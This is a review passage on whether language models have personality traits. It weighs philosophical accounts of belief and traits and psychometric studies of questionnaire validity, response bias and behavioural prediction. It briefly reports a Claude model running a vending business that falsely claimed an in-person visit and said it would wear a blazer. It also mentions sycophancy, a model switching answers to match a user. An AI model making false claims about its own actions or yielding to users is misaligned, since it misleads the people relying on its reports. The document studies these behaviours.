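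Jerry Fodor's representationalism requires much more. To believe something, a system must have an inner state that represents it and that has the right effects on other states and on behaviour. Fodor also required these states to have parts that recombine, as words do, so that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. On this view, a system could behave just like a believer and have no beliefs, so test behaviour is only indirect evidence, and researchers must also examine the system's internal workings. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add conditions drawn from human psychology, for instance that evidence against a belief puts the believer in an unpleasant state. Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, thinks language models are unlikely to meet such conditions.

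Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, that is, by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it makes the system do. The material doesn't matter, so running on silicon doesn't rule a model out. Some inner state has to play the role, which is more than an interpretationist requires, but that state doesn't need a sentence-like structure. How demanding this test is for a model depends on how finely we describe the role. A model might well have agreeableness if that is just whatever makes a system soften its criticism and yield in disputes, but no model has it if the role also includes blushing when rebuked.

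### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't discuss personality, but a radical about traits has to address many of the same questions. They divide the question into two parts, whether models have inner states that represent the world and whether models have robust dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first and leave the second open.

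For the first part, they take five conditions from the philosophical literature. A representation should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, on the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text. The probe used these numbers to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

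A probe's success in reading the board position from the model's activations doesn't alone show that the model uses a representation of the board. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which the probe had learned to compute the position. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The researchers had also left a quarter of the possible games out of training, and the model did equally well on those. As for selection, training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this close enough to natural selection for the purpose.

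This premise could still fail. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT relies partly on a large collection of local rules and has no single coherent picture of the board. Othello is also a small world with fixed rules, unlike ordinary conversation, and the evidence about more everyday content is weaker. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that were supposed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and Millière and Buckner report that these did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on. A process that rewards good predictions of text also may not reward tracking the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world is often a good way to predict text, since a model that has grasped some physics will do better at continuing a physics textbook.

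The premise that language models have representations looks fairly secure if the notion of representation is modest. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that representation comes in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions a little. But a radical can't infer traits from representations alone, because a trait has to show in what the model does. A novelist can represent cruelty in great detail without being cruel, and a model's rich representation of agreeableness may just be information about what agreeable people are like.

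One objection to attributing beliefs and desires to language models is that they can only produce text, which hardly counts as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. As evidence of planning, they cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, refuses. Having previously played the responder didn't change a newer ChatGPT model's offers, but it led an older model to offer more. Goldstein and Levinstein take this kind of adjustment to suggest strategic thinking. It could also be an effect of earlier text on later text, as a sceptic would expect.

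Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools, are better evidence. They can split a programming job into parts, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The first is that users set the agent's goals, but this objection seems weak because employees also pursue goals that somebody else has set. The second is that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, which matters less where a product keeps a memory for each user. The third is more serious: training may have left a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order among them, so the agent might behave agreeably in one kind of task but not in another.

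They regard instability as the greatest threat, because it is hard to see a model as pursuing any one goal if a slightly different prompt makes it behave very differently. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different behaviour.

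On the first reply, the agent exists for only one conversation, so it could have beliefs and desires but may not last long enough to have traits. The second reply, that the model aims to please the user, would give the model something very like agreeableness. But almost any answer can be read as an attempt to please, including flattery and, if the user wanted it, blunt advice. A radical who relies on this reply therefore has to say in advance what a model with that goal would not do.

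Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists. There is less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but researchers with access to a model's weights can inspect every activation, which is impossible with a brain.

### Shevlin's three frameworks

Shevlin sorts views about AI minds into three frameworks. In the first, language models are mindless machines, and it is both false and inappropriate to attribute mental states to them. People often defend this view by saying that a full description of the algorithm leaves psychology nothing to explain. Shevlin replies with the cognitive scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. We can describe how people sense temperature in all three ways, and none of the descriptions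 makes the others redundant. Likewise, describing a language model as predicting the next token does not make other kinds of description redundant.

Shevlin concedes that some mental concepts depend on the mechanism. By some estimates, about 4% of people have no mental imagery, yet many of them do well on tasks such as rotating an object in the mind. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Shevlin calls concepts like imagery "deep", and calls concepts like belief and desire "shallow" because they depend mostly on behaviour and general function.

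His distinction suggests that the Big Five traits should be judged separately. Agreeableness and conscientiousness seem fairly shallow, since we judge them largely by conduct. Neuroticism looks deep because it is a tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. A radical could reasonably claim that a model is conscientious while refusing to interpret its neuroticism score.

The second framework treats models as mere role-players. Describing them in mental terms is false but useful, as when we predict what a character in a play will do next. The third treats them as minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Shevlin compares belief with vision. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, yet we say that both see. Similarly, models probably lack belief if we mean the specifically human kind, but they may have it if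 we mean a wider kind that covers both humans and machines. He doesn't think every system would count as a believer in this wider sense, because a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas a language model's cover nearly everything people write about.

Even the third framework only partly supports the radical position on traits. A minimal agent might have beliefs about a user's question and a desire to answer it, but little or no personality.

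### What would bear the trait

Suppose a researcher gives one model the same agreeableness questionnaire under three system prompts, and it scores 4.6 as an ordinary assistant, 3.4 as a weary night nurse, and 1.9 as a ruthless divorce lawyer. We can't say how agreeable the model is until we decide what "the model" refers to.

The weights are one candidate. They were the same all three times, so if they have a trait, no single one of the three scores can measure it. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, thinks that a model trained only to predict text is the wrong sort of thing to have a mind or a personality. He calls such models "agent smoothies" because they blend so many people's outlooks. If you insult one, it may answer angrily, but once you delete the insult from the prompt, no trace of the quarrel remains. He grants that system prompts and longer memories make newer chatbots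 steadier, though he suspects that these only avoid the problem without solving it.

The weights might still carry a tendency that shows in every role. Say that a second model scores 4.2, 3.0 and 1.5 under the same three prompts. We can split the score of model $m$ under prompt $p$ into parts:

$$x_{mp} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{mp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all six scores, $\alpha_m$ is the amount the model adds in every role, $\beta_p$ is the amount the role adds for every model, and $\gamma_{mp}$ is any effect specific to this model in this role. The average is 3.1. The role effects are large (+1.3 for the assistant, +0.1 for the nurse and −1.4 for the lawyer), the model effects are small (+0.2 for the first model and −0.2 for the second), and $\gamma_{mp}$ is always zero. So the first model is 0.4 points more agreeable than the second in every role.

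If the same gap appeared in the models' conduct, someone who thinks traits are summaries of conduct could call it a trait of the weights. The trait would be modest and would depend on the researcher's choice of roles. The gap might disappear or reverse with three other prompts, so testing the claim would require a wide and fairly chosen set of prompts.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a smaller unit. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) lists the candidates he considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread, which is roughly one continuing conversation. Hardware is a poor candidate because different machines may handle successive messages in the same conversation. Chalmers settles on virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and ascribes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires"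 to them. The prefix leaves open whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense. Congdon objects that philosophers will have to settle that question eventually. On Chalmers's view, the three questionnaires tested three different entities, so it is not puzzling that their results differed. A drawback of this view is that a trait lasts only as long as its thread.

The trait may instead belong to the character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of chatbots as playing roles. This lets us use everyday psychology to follow what a character says without concluding that the system behind it has a mind. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly treats our exchanges with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. The lawyer would then be ruthless in the way Lady Macbeth is. Role-play accounts deal well with some odd behaviour. When Anthropic had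 a Claude model run a vending-machine business in its offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. A role-play account can treat these claims as part of the character rather than as evidence that the model believed it had a body and clothes.

Like a language model, a human actor who answered a questionnaire in character as a nurse and then as a lawyer would produce different profiles. We would not conclude that the actor had no personality, but we would want to question them out of character to learn about it. Shevlin uses this comparison against the strong version of the role-play view, which holds that there are no mental states behind the role. A character on stage sounds angry because a real person intends it to. If nothing similar is behind a model's characters, a defender of the view has to find another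 explanation of why psychology predicts them so well. Shevlin notes that Shanahan and colleagues recognise this difficulty.

The training text might provide that explanation. Shevlin compares it to exquisite corpse, a game in which the Surrealists took turns adding to a picture or story while seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result is usually coherent although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits early models and models without post-training, which drift from one voice to another. It fits current assistants less well, because they behave fairly consistently while looking things up, taking in new information and working with other agents.

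On this reply, post-training gives one character, the assistant, a privileged place. The model plays the assistant by default, and the assistant may still influence the model's other roles. If the model plays a lawyer who is merciless to the other side but still won't help a client forge a document, the assistant seems to be playing the lawyer, as an actor plays a part.

But an actor also has a life offstage, whereas a model is always answering some prompt. Even with no system prompt, it answers in a voice that its developers trained. We could describe the assistant as the actor or as the part the model plays most often. If the assistant is the actor, its dispositions should persist when the model plays the nurse or the lawyer, and researchers may be able to find them at work in the model's activations. If it is only another part, its dispositions should disappear when the prompt changes.

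Until that is clear, it is probably most useful to attribute traits to a named version of the post-trained assistant, under a stated range of prompts. The assistant lasts longer than a conversation, is more definite than the weights, and is what most people are talking to. The examples of the nurse and the lawyer then show how far its manner extends.

Most of the accounts can apply to these bearers even if none of them is conscious. Schwitzgebel's is a partial exception because his stereotypes include feelings. John Searle's view is a clearer exception, since he held that only conscious beings have thoughts that are really about anything. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, and add that even a system with some limited agency need not be conscious.

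Applied to agreeableness, the accounts set these standards:

| Account | What would be enough | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Traits as summaries | Over many real tasks, the model does more agreeable things than a stated comparison group | The lead depends on which tasks or prompts the researcher chose |
| Traits as causes | Something inside the model produces the agreeable acts, and changing it changes them | Unrelated mechanisms produce the acts in different situations |
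| Dispositionalism | The model matches most of the stereotype, in conduct as well as words | It only describes itself as agreeable, or the stereotype consists largely of feelings |
| Interpretationism | "It wants to get along with people" explains its behaviour better than rival descriptions do | Its behaviour shifts too much with the wording for any one goal to fit |
| Representationalism | Structured inner states represent getting along as a goal and guide behaviour accordingly | The states exist but do not guide behaviour |
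| Functionalism | An inner state has the causes and effects that define agreeableness | The definition includes bodily or emotional effects that the model lacks |
| Mere role-play | Nothing would make the model agreeable; only the character is, within the fiction | The same manner shows through in every role |

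## Whether questionnaire scores measure a stable trait

Under nearly every definition of a trait, questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of one. They are often good evidence for people because psychologists have checked that differences in the answers reflect lasting differences between people. Researchers have run similar checks on language models since about 2023. Much of the apparent contradiction in their results arises because some studies compared many runs of one model, some compared many roles played by one model, and others compared many different models.

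### The measurement model

To compare people with language models, we can take the earlier equation for a test answer and let the intercept $\mu$ and the loading $\lambda$ differ between the two groups. For respondent $i$ in group $g$, the answer to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j^{(g)} + \lambda_j^{(g)}\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

If we set the scale so that $\theta = 0$ is the average level of the trait, the intercept $\mu$ is the answer that a respondent at that level tends to give. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit.

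Suppose that for "I am considerate" people have an intercept of 3.6 and a loading of 0.5. A person one unit above average in agreeableness then tends to answer 4.1. Suppose also that post-training has made a model rate every pleasant statement half a point higher, so its intercept is 4.1 and its loading is still 0.5. This model answers 4.1 even if its agreeableness is average. If we interpret its answer as we would a person's, we overestimate its agreeableness by one unit.

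Measurement invariance rules this out. In the strict form that Sühr and colleagues use, respondents with the same level of the trait must have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(x \mid \theta, g) = P(x \mid \theta)$$

A weaker form requires only equal loadings. It holds in the example, so we could study how differences in agreeableness relate to other variables in each group. But comparing the average agreeableness of people and models requires equal intercepts too.

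Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that a test measures agreeableness. Sühr and colleagues use a definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, as do Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*. Under this definition, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Researchers can show statistically that answers to a set of items rise and fall together, but they also need a theory of agreeableness to say that it causes this pattern, rather than something else the items share.

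### Repeated runs of one model

Researchers can only estimate a loading from respondents who differ in the trait. If the errors on items $j$ and $k$ are unrelated, the answers to the two items vary together by

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k) = \lambda_j\lambda_k\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

When all respondents have the same level of the trait, $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is zero, and the answers don't correlate with each other, no matter how strongly each depends on the trait.

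This is a problem for a common design, in which researchers give one model the same questionnaire many times and treat each run as a person. Sühr and colleagues ran GPT-4 100 times at temperature 1 on a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. One item, a statement about being inventive, is supposed to reflect openness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60 on openness and 0.22 or less on each of the other four traits. In GPT-4's runs, its loading on openness was 0.25, about the same as on neuroticism. Squaring the openness loadings shows that openness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

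The researchers conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's openness if we treat its runs as a population. That is right, but a model with a fixed level of openness could have produced the same result, because the runs differed only in which tokens were randomly drawn and how those tokens affected later answers. GPT-4 also answered 18 of the 60 items the same way in every run, and the researchers had to leave these out because factor analysis needs variation. Yet we might expect a very stable disposition to produce answers that never change.

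Peereboom and colleagues used the same design in 2024 with three models that are now several generations old. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and collected about 400 runs each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, at temperatures between 0 and 1. One questionnaire covers six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other covers "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. If they had compared only averages, they would have reported that GPT-3.5 was more sadistic than people. But people who scored high on honesty-humility tended to score low on the dark traits, with four correlations from −0.33 to −0.57. For GPT-3.5, all four were about +0.4, so runs that scored high on honesty-humility also tended to score high on sadism and the other dark traits.

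The six traits also did not emerge from the models' answers. The standard analysis gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse. The researchers then used software to search for any grouping of items. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, those for which agreement counts against the trait. The human answers didn't fit the expected structure well either, but they formed groups that made sense.

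Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure the same traits in these models as in people, and that the models may not have the traits at all. The evidence is much better for the first conclusion than for the second. Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor that describes differences between people need not exist within any one of them. In a typing class, the faster typists usually make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but each typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. Similarly, extraversion describes how people differ, and one person's answers on 400 different days might show no extraversion factor.

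If 400 runs of GPT-4 are like one person tested on 400 occasions, failing to find a factor across those runs is poor evidence against a trait. Peereboom and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even if a model is like an individual, we should still expect its honesty and dark traits to correlate negatively. But as the example of the typists shows, a correlation between people can be reversed within each person.

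Borsboom's point is equally a problem for the radical position. If researchers found a clear agreeableness factor across hundreds of models, it would describe how the models differ, but it wouldn't show that any one model contains something corresponding to the factor.

### Agreement with opposite statements

A factor made of reverse-scored items can also arise more simply, when a model tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. Suppose a model answers 4 ("agree") to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". After reverse scoring, the answers count as 4 and 2, so its extraversion score is 3, the middle of the scale. That score suggests average extraversion, but it results from the model agreeing with two opposite statements.

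Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the tendency to agree. Let $\bar R_f$ be a respondent's average raw answer to the items that count towards a trait, and $\bar R_r$ the average raw answer to the items that count against it. On a 1-to-5 scale, the estimates of the trait and of the response bias are

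$$\hat\theta = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - 3$$

The model that agreed twice gets $\hat\theta = 3$ and $\hat b = +1$. A person who answers 4 to "talkative" and 2 to "quiet" gets $\hat\theta = 4$ and $\hat b = 0$. The calculation needs both kinds of item, because the model and the person would both score 4 on a questionnaire with only the "talkative" item.

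Early models had a strong tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three of them with more than a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. Its measure of agreement, which equals $2\hat b$, averaged close to zero for people and was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than for 89% of people but within the human range.

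Meyer and colleagues tested whether newer models are better. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 post-trained models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each model counted as one respondent and answered at temperature zero, with each item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

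The test compares each respondent's average on the two kinds of item. When respondents differ mainly in extraversion, the ones who agree most with "talkative" agree least with "quiet", and the two averages correlate negatively. When they differ mainly in how high they rate everything, the averages correlate positively. In terms of variances,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \mathrm{Var}(b) - \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

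A positive result means that response bias varies more than the trait, and a negative result means the opposite. The correlations came out with opposite signs for people and models on all five traits:

| Trait | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

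Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the systematic variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but excluding them didn't change the sign of any correlation.

Response bias can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Psychologists often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when answers to the items on a scale rise and fall together. Meyer and colleagues calculated alpha for 29 scales and tasks, 24 of them about taking risks. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as very good. On balanced scales, it was around zero. Across all 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between alpha and the share of reversed items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

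Choice tasks had the same problem as questionnaires. A model that tends to choose option B appears risk-seeking if B is always the riskier gamble.

The result hardly changed when the researchers dropped the reversed items that contain negation, so models' frequent trouble with negation doesn't explain the bias. Nor does a habit of agreeing to please the user, which would push every model towards agreement, whereas some leaned towards the low end of the scale. Among open models, the bias declined only slightly with size, and not significantly for any trait, so it isn't only a flaw of weak models. On the instruments with both reversed and non-reversed items, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person.

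This is strong evidence that ranking models by their questionnaire scores mostly ranks them by response bias. It is weaker evidence about whether a given model has a trait, because the 81–90% figure describes differences between models. If everyone in a room is exactly 1.80 metres tall, all the variation in our measurements is measurement error, but the people still have a height. Similarly, if all developers trained equally considerate assistants, response bias would account for nearly all the variation in the assistants' scores.

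If the models were uniformly considerate assistants, they should all score high on agreeableness, but their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on every trait. This evidence is only partial, because most of the 56 models were fairly small open ones, and Meyer and colleagues regard ten proprietary models as too few to analyse separately.

Meyer and colleagues also found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, at least within one type of test. So a model's answers can reflect a lasting characteristic, but that characteristic is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, not the trait the questionnaire is named after. They leave open whether the fault lies with the models or with tests that include items such as "I like to go to parties", and they don't conclude that models lack dispositions.

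### One model in many roles

The best questionnaire evidence for traits comes from a study that varied the role the model was asked to adopt. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families (*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, 2023 preprint; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Before each item, the model read a short self-description to adopt, which might mention a liking for remodelling homes or a peanut allergy. The researchers combined 50 self-descriptions with five ways to introduce the item and five ways to present the answer options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent took two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes such as aggression and creativity.

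The researchers then applied the checks that psychologists use for human tests. Scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires should correlate strongly, and the average correlation was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B. Scores for different traits should correlate much less, and the researchers required an average gap of at least 0.40. The gap was 0.51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 for GPT-4o, but only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-3.5's simulated people scored consistently, but their traits were not clearly differentiated. Scores should also relate to other attributes as they do in people. Conscientious people tend to value achievement, and the two correlated at 0.74 in Flan-PaLM 540B.

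Models without instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, failed almost completely. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.00 for the largest Llama 2 model and at 0.82 for its chat version. Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to set the traits with adjectives such as "talkative" at nine levels of intensity. The scores closely followed the requested level in eleven of the twelve models they tried this on. They conclude that personality measurements are reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts.

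This finding is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' result. Both teams used the same kind of 300-item questionnaire, which has roughly equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. If the 1,250 simulated respondents had differed mainly in their tendency to agree, the effects on the two kinds of item would have cancelled out and reliability would have been near zero. For Flan-PaLM 62B, it was in the mid to high 0.90s. So when one model plays many roles, its answers depend on what the items mean. When different models answer without a role, the differences between them come mostly from response bias. Only the first finding looks like personality, and it is the personality of the roles the model plays.

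Other studies that had models play roles have been less successful. In a 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a Big Five questionnaire as 100 different characters. The items didn't group into the five traits for any model, whether or not it saw its earlier answers. All three models are old, but the test was also harder because it required individual items to group correctly. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly correlated total scores and examined the grouping of items only as a side analysis.

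### Knowing how human answers go together

A model could pass most of these checks just by using patterns in its training text, which describes sociable people, for example, as tending to be talkative, cheerful and fond of parties. If a prompt hints that a character is sociable, the model can predict how that character would answer hundreds of other items. The answers will be consistent, and scores on two questionnaires will agree. A good novelist could probably do the same for 1,250 characters, and we wouldn't attribute all those personalities to the novelist.

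Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, show that models have this kind of knowledge. They used 249 pairs of items from a human personality questionnaire, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, 254 members of the public and 272 academics in psychology and related fields, from graduate students to professors, to predict the correlation, from −1 to +1, between people's answers to the two items in each pair. Each model predicted better than the vast majority of individuals in both groups, though the experts' median predictions for each pair were better than the models' predictions.

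The models in that experiment could predict the structure of human personality without describing themselves or answering as anyone else. GPT-4o was also one of the two models whose simulated respondents scored most consistently across questionnaires.

Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest something similar. They found that reliability and validity improved along with reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning, and suppose that the same mechanisms help a model emulate human traits. This would also explain the failures. A model without instruction tuning was trained on much the same text and presumably contains much the same information about people, but isn't good at using it to fill in a form.

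The explanation accounts for how answers correlate, but not for how high or low the scores are. Knowing how considerate people describe themselves doesn't settle whether an assistant with no assigned role will describe itself as considerate. A model could also know about a trait and have it, just as people can recognise talkativeness in others whether or not they are talkative themselves. Knowledge also can't explain why a model agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", since a model that used what it knew about people would not do this.

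A human-like structure in a model's answers is weak evidence that it has traits, because knowledge of how traits correlate in people would produce the same structure. A better test would look for cases where the two explanations predict different answers. Suppose a model is polite but careless in its conduct, although politeness and care go together in people. If it merely reproduces human correlations, it should describe itself as both polite and careful. If it instead described itself as polite but careless, its knowledge of people couldn't explain that answer.

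### Flattering and troubled self-descriptions

Balanced items correct for the tendency to agree but not for the tendency to give a good impression. A respondent who wants to look good will agree with "I keep my promises" and disagree with "I let people down", just as a reliable person would. Meyer and colleagues point out that their analysis would therefore count social desirability as trait rather than response bias. Social desirability could well affect the scores, since all three GPT models that Peereboom and colleagues tested scored higher than people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

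Some questionnaires include a "lie scale", which asks about small faults that nearly everyone has. A person who denies them all is probably trying to look good. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* gives 22 models 11 questionnaires and finds raised scores on such a scale for 18 of them. The researchers attribute this to post-training, which rewards safe and helpful behaviour. But a lie scale assumes that the respondent has these faults, and a model that denies ever having lost its temper or gossiped about a colleague may be telling the truth.

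Nearly all the same models also scored high on neuroticism, which is odd if their answers were skewed toward making a good impression. Response bias might explain this, since a model that tends to answer "yes" will score as neurotic on any scale where "yes" is usually the neurotic answer.

The study's main evidence for traits is that the profiles were stable. The researchers gave each questionnaire three times at each of four temperature settings. Scores on the personality questionnaires hardly changed, while scores for depression and anxiety varied most. The researchers note that symptoms are also less stable than personality in people. However, they measured variation as a percentage of the average score, which exaggerates variation on scales with low averages. A standard deviation of 2 points is 4% of an average of 50 but 100% of an average of 2. Half of DeepSeek-R1's scales didn't change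 across runs, but its least stable one varied by 224%.

Stability across temperatures is also a fairly easy test to pass. A stable disposition should survive changes in the wording and order of the questions as well, but the researchers varied neither. The models also saw each whole questionnaire at once, so they could make their answers consistent. When asked to explain their choices, many mentioned avoiding contradictions. One, o4-mini, wrote that it had no real self and so had always chosen "1". The researchers warn that such explanations may not describe how the models arrived at their answers, but if o4-mini's is accurate, its profile is perfectly stable without reflecting any trait.

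All the testing was in Russian, and the researchers accept that the language and its cultural context may have affected the results. Comparisons between languages also need measurement invariance. If a model scored higher for anxiety in Russian than in English, the cause might be a real difference in how it behaves in each language, or a stronger word for worry in one translation.

In a small pilot, 15 people took the questionnaires and then gave them to the chatbot they regularly used. Each person's 40 scores correlated with their chatbot's, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.88. But nearly everyone scores low on some of the same scales, so a chatbot's profile would probably correlate with a stranger's too. To show that chatbots adapt to their users, researchers would have to find that chatbots resemble their own users more than they resemble other people.

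The researchers claim less than their title suggests. They use "psychological profile" as shorthand for a pattern of answers, call clinical terms such as "depression" metaphorical, and tell readers not to take the profiles as evidence of psychological traits in the human sense.

For *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients for up to four weeks. They first asked open questions about each model's past, beliefs and fears, then gave it standard psychiatric questionnaires. All three models' scores reached the human cut-offs for several disorders, and Gemini's were severe. Grok and Gemini also described their training as a traumatic childhood with strict parents. Khadangi and colleagues argue that this goes beyond role-play and that the models have taken on a lasting picture of themselves as distressed, which the paper calls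 "synthetic psychopathology". They do not claim that the models feel anything.

Their own results give a reason for doubt. The models reported many symptoms when the questions came one at a time, as in therapy. When they got a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and reported few. A distressed person might also hide symptoms on a form, so the difference doesn't prove that the distress was only a performance. But weeks of therapy questions are also a long prompt that invites the model to play a troubled client. To rule this out, researchers would need to find the same distress in conversations that don't prompt it.

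### Tests designed for models

If questionnaires made for humans are the problem, researchers could design new ones for models. Sühr and colleagues' position paper suggests starting from the ways in which models actually differ. Anxiety and trust might mean nothing for a model, and some dimension that nobody needs for describing people might be important. Meyer and colleagues propose an easier fix for existing tests, reversing the order of the answer scale on half the items. This might separate response bias from the trait without rewriting any items, but nobody has tried it.

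In a method by Kriegmair and Wulff, models judge more than 100,000 words. The analysis splits the variation in these judgments into what the models share, each model's general tendency towards one end of the scale, and each model's distinctive reactions to particular words. Only these distinctive reactions would be a behavioural fingerprint of the model. A general response bias, the main flaw of the questionnaires, can't produce them. But a consistent way of rating words is far from a trait like agreeableness, which has to show in how a model treats the people it talks to.

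## Whether measured traits predict what models do

If an agreeableness questionnaire works, people who score high on it should also behave more agreeably outside the test. Psychologists call how well a test score predicts something outside the test its predictive validity, and they usually express it as a correlation between the scores and a record of what people did. Reliable scores aren't enough, because someone could give the same flattering answers every year and still be consistently rude to people.

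Even for people, the correlations are modest. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that trait scores seldom correlate with behaviour in a particular situation at more than about 0.3, which means they account for at most 9% of the differences between people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, put the usual limit for specific behaviours nearer 0.20. Defenders of traits, notably Seymour Epstein, answered that one act is a poor sample of how someone behaves, because mood, company and luck affect it too. Averaging over many acts cancels out much of that. If each act correlates $r$ with the trait score, and any two acts correlate $\rho$ with each other, the score's correlation with the average of $n$ acts is

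$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.15$, the correlation rises to about 0.68 when we average 20 acts. One curt conversation is therefore very little evidence against a model's high agreeableness score. But if $r$ is zero, the correlation stays at zero however many acts we average.

### Self-reports and behaviour in the same model

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared what 12 post-trained models reported about themselves with what they did. Six were small open models and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which is the ability to control oneself and stick to goals. It then did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

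- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards win points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias.** The model matches terms for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, half of which involve invented things, and rates its confidence twice. One score is how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and another is how well the two ratings match each other.
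- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma that has no correct answer, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion. The score reflects whether it switches.

Han and colleagues used earlier research on people to predict how each trait should relate to behavior on each task. For instance, extraverts take more risks, and people with good self-regulation stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

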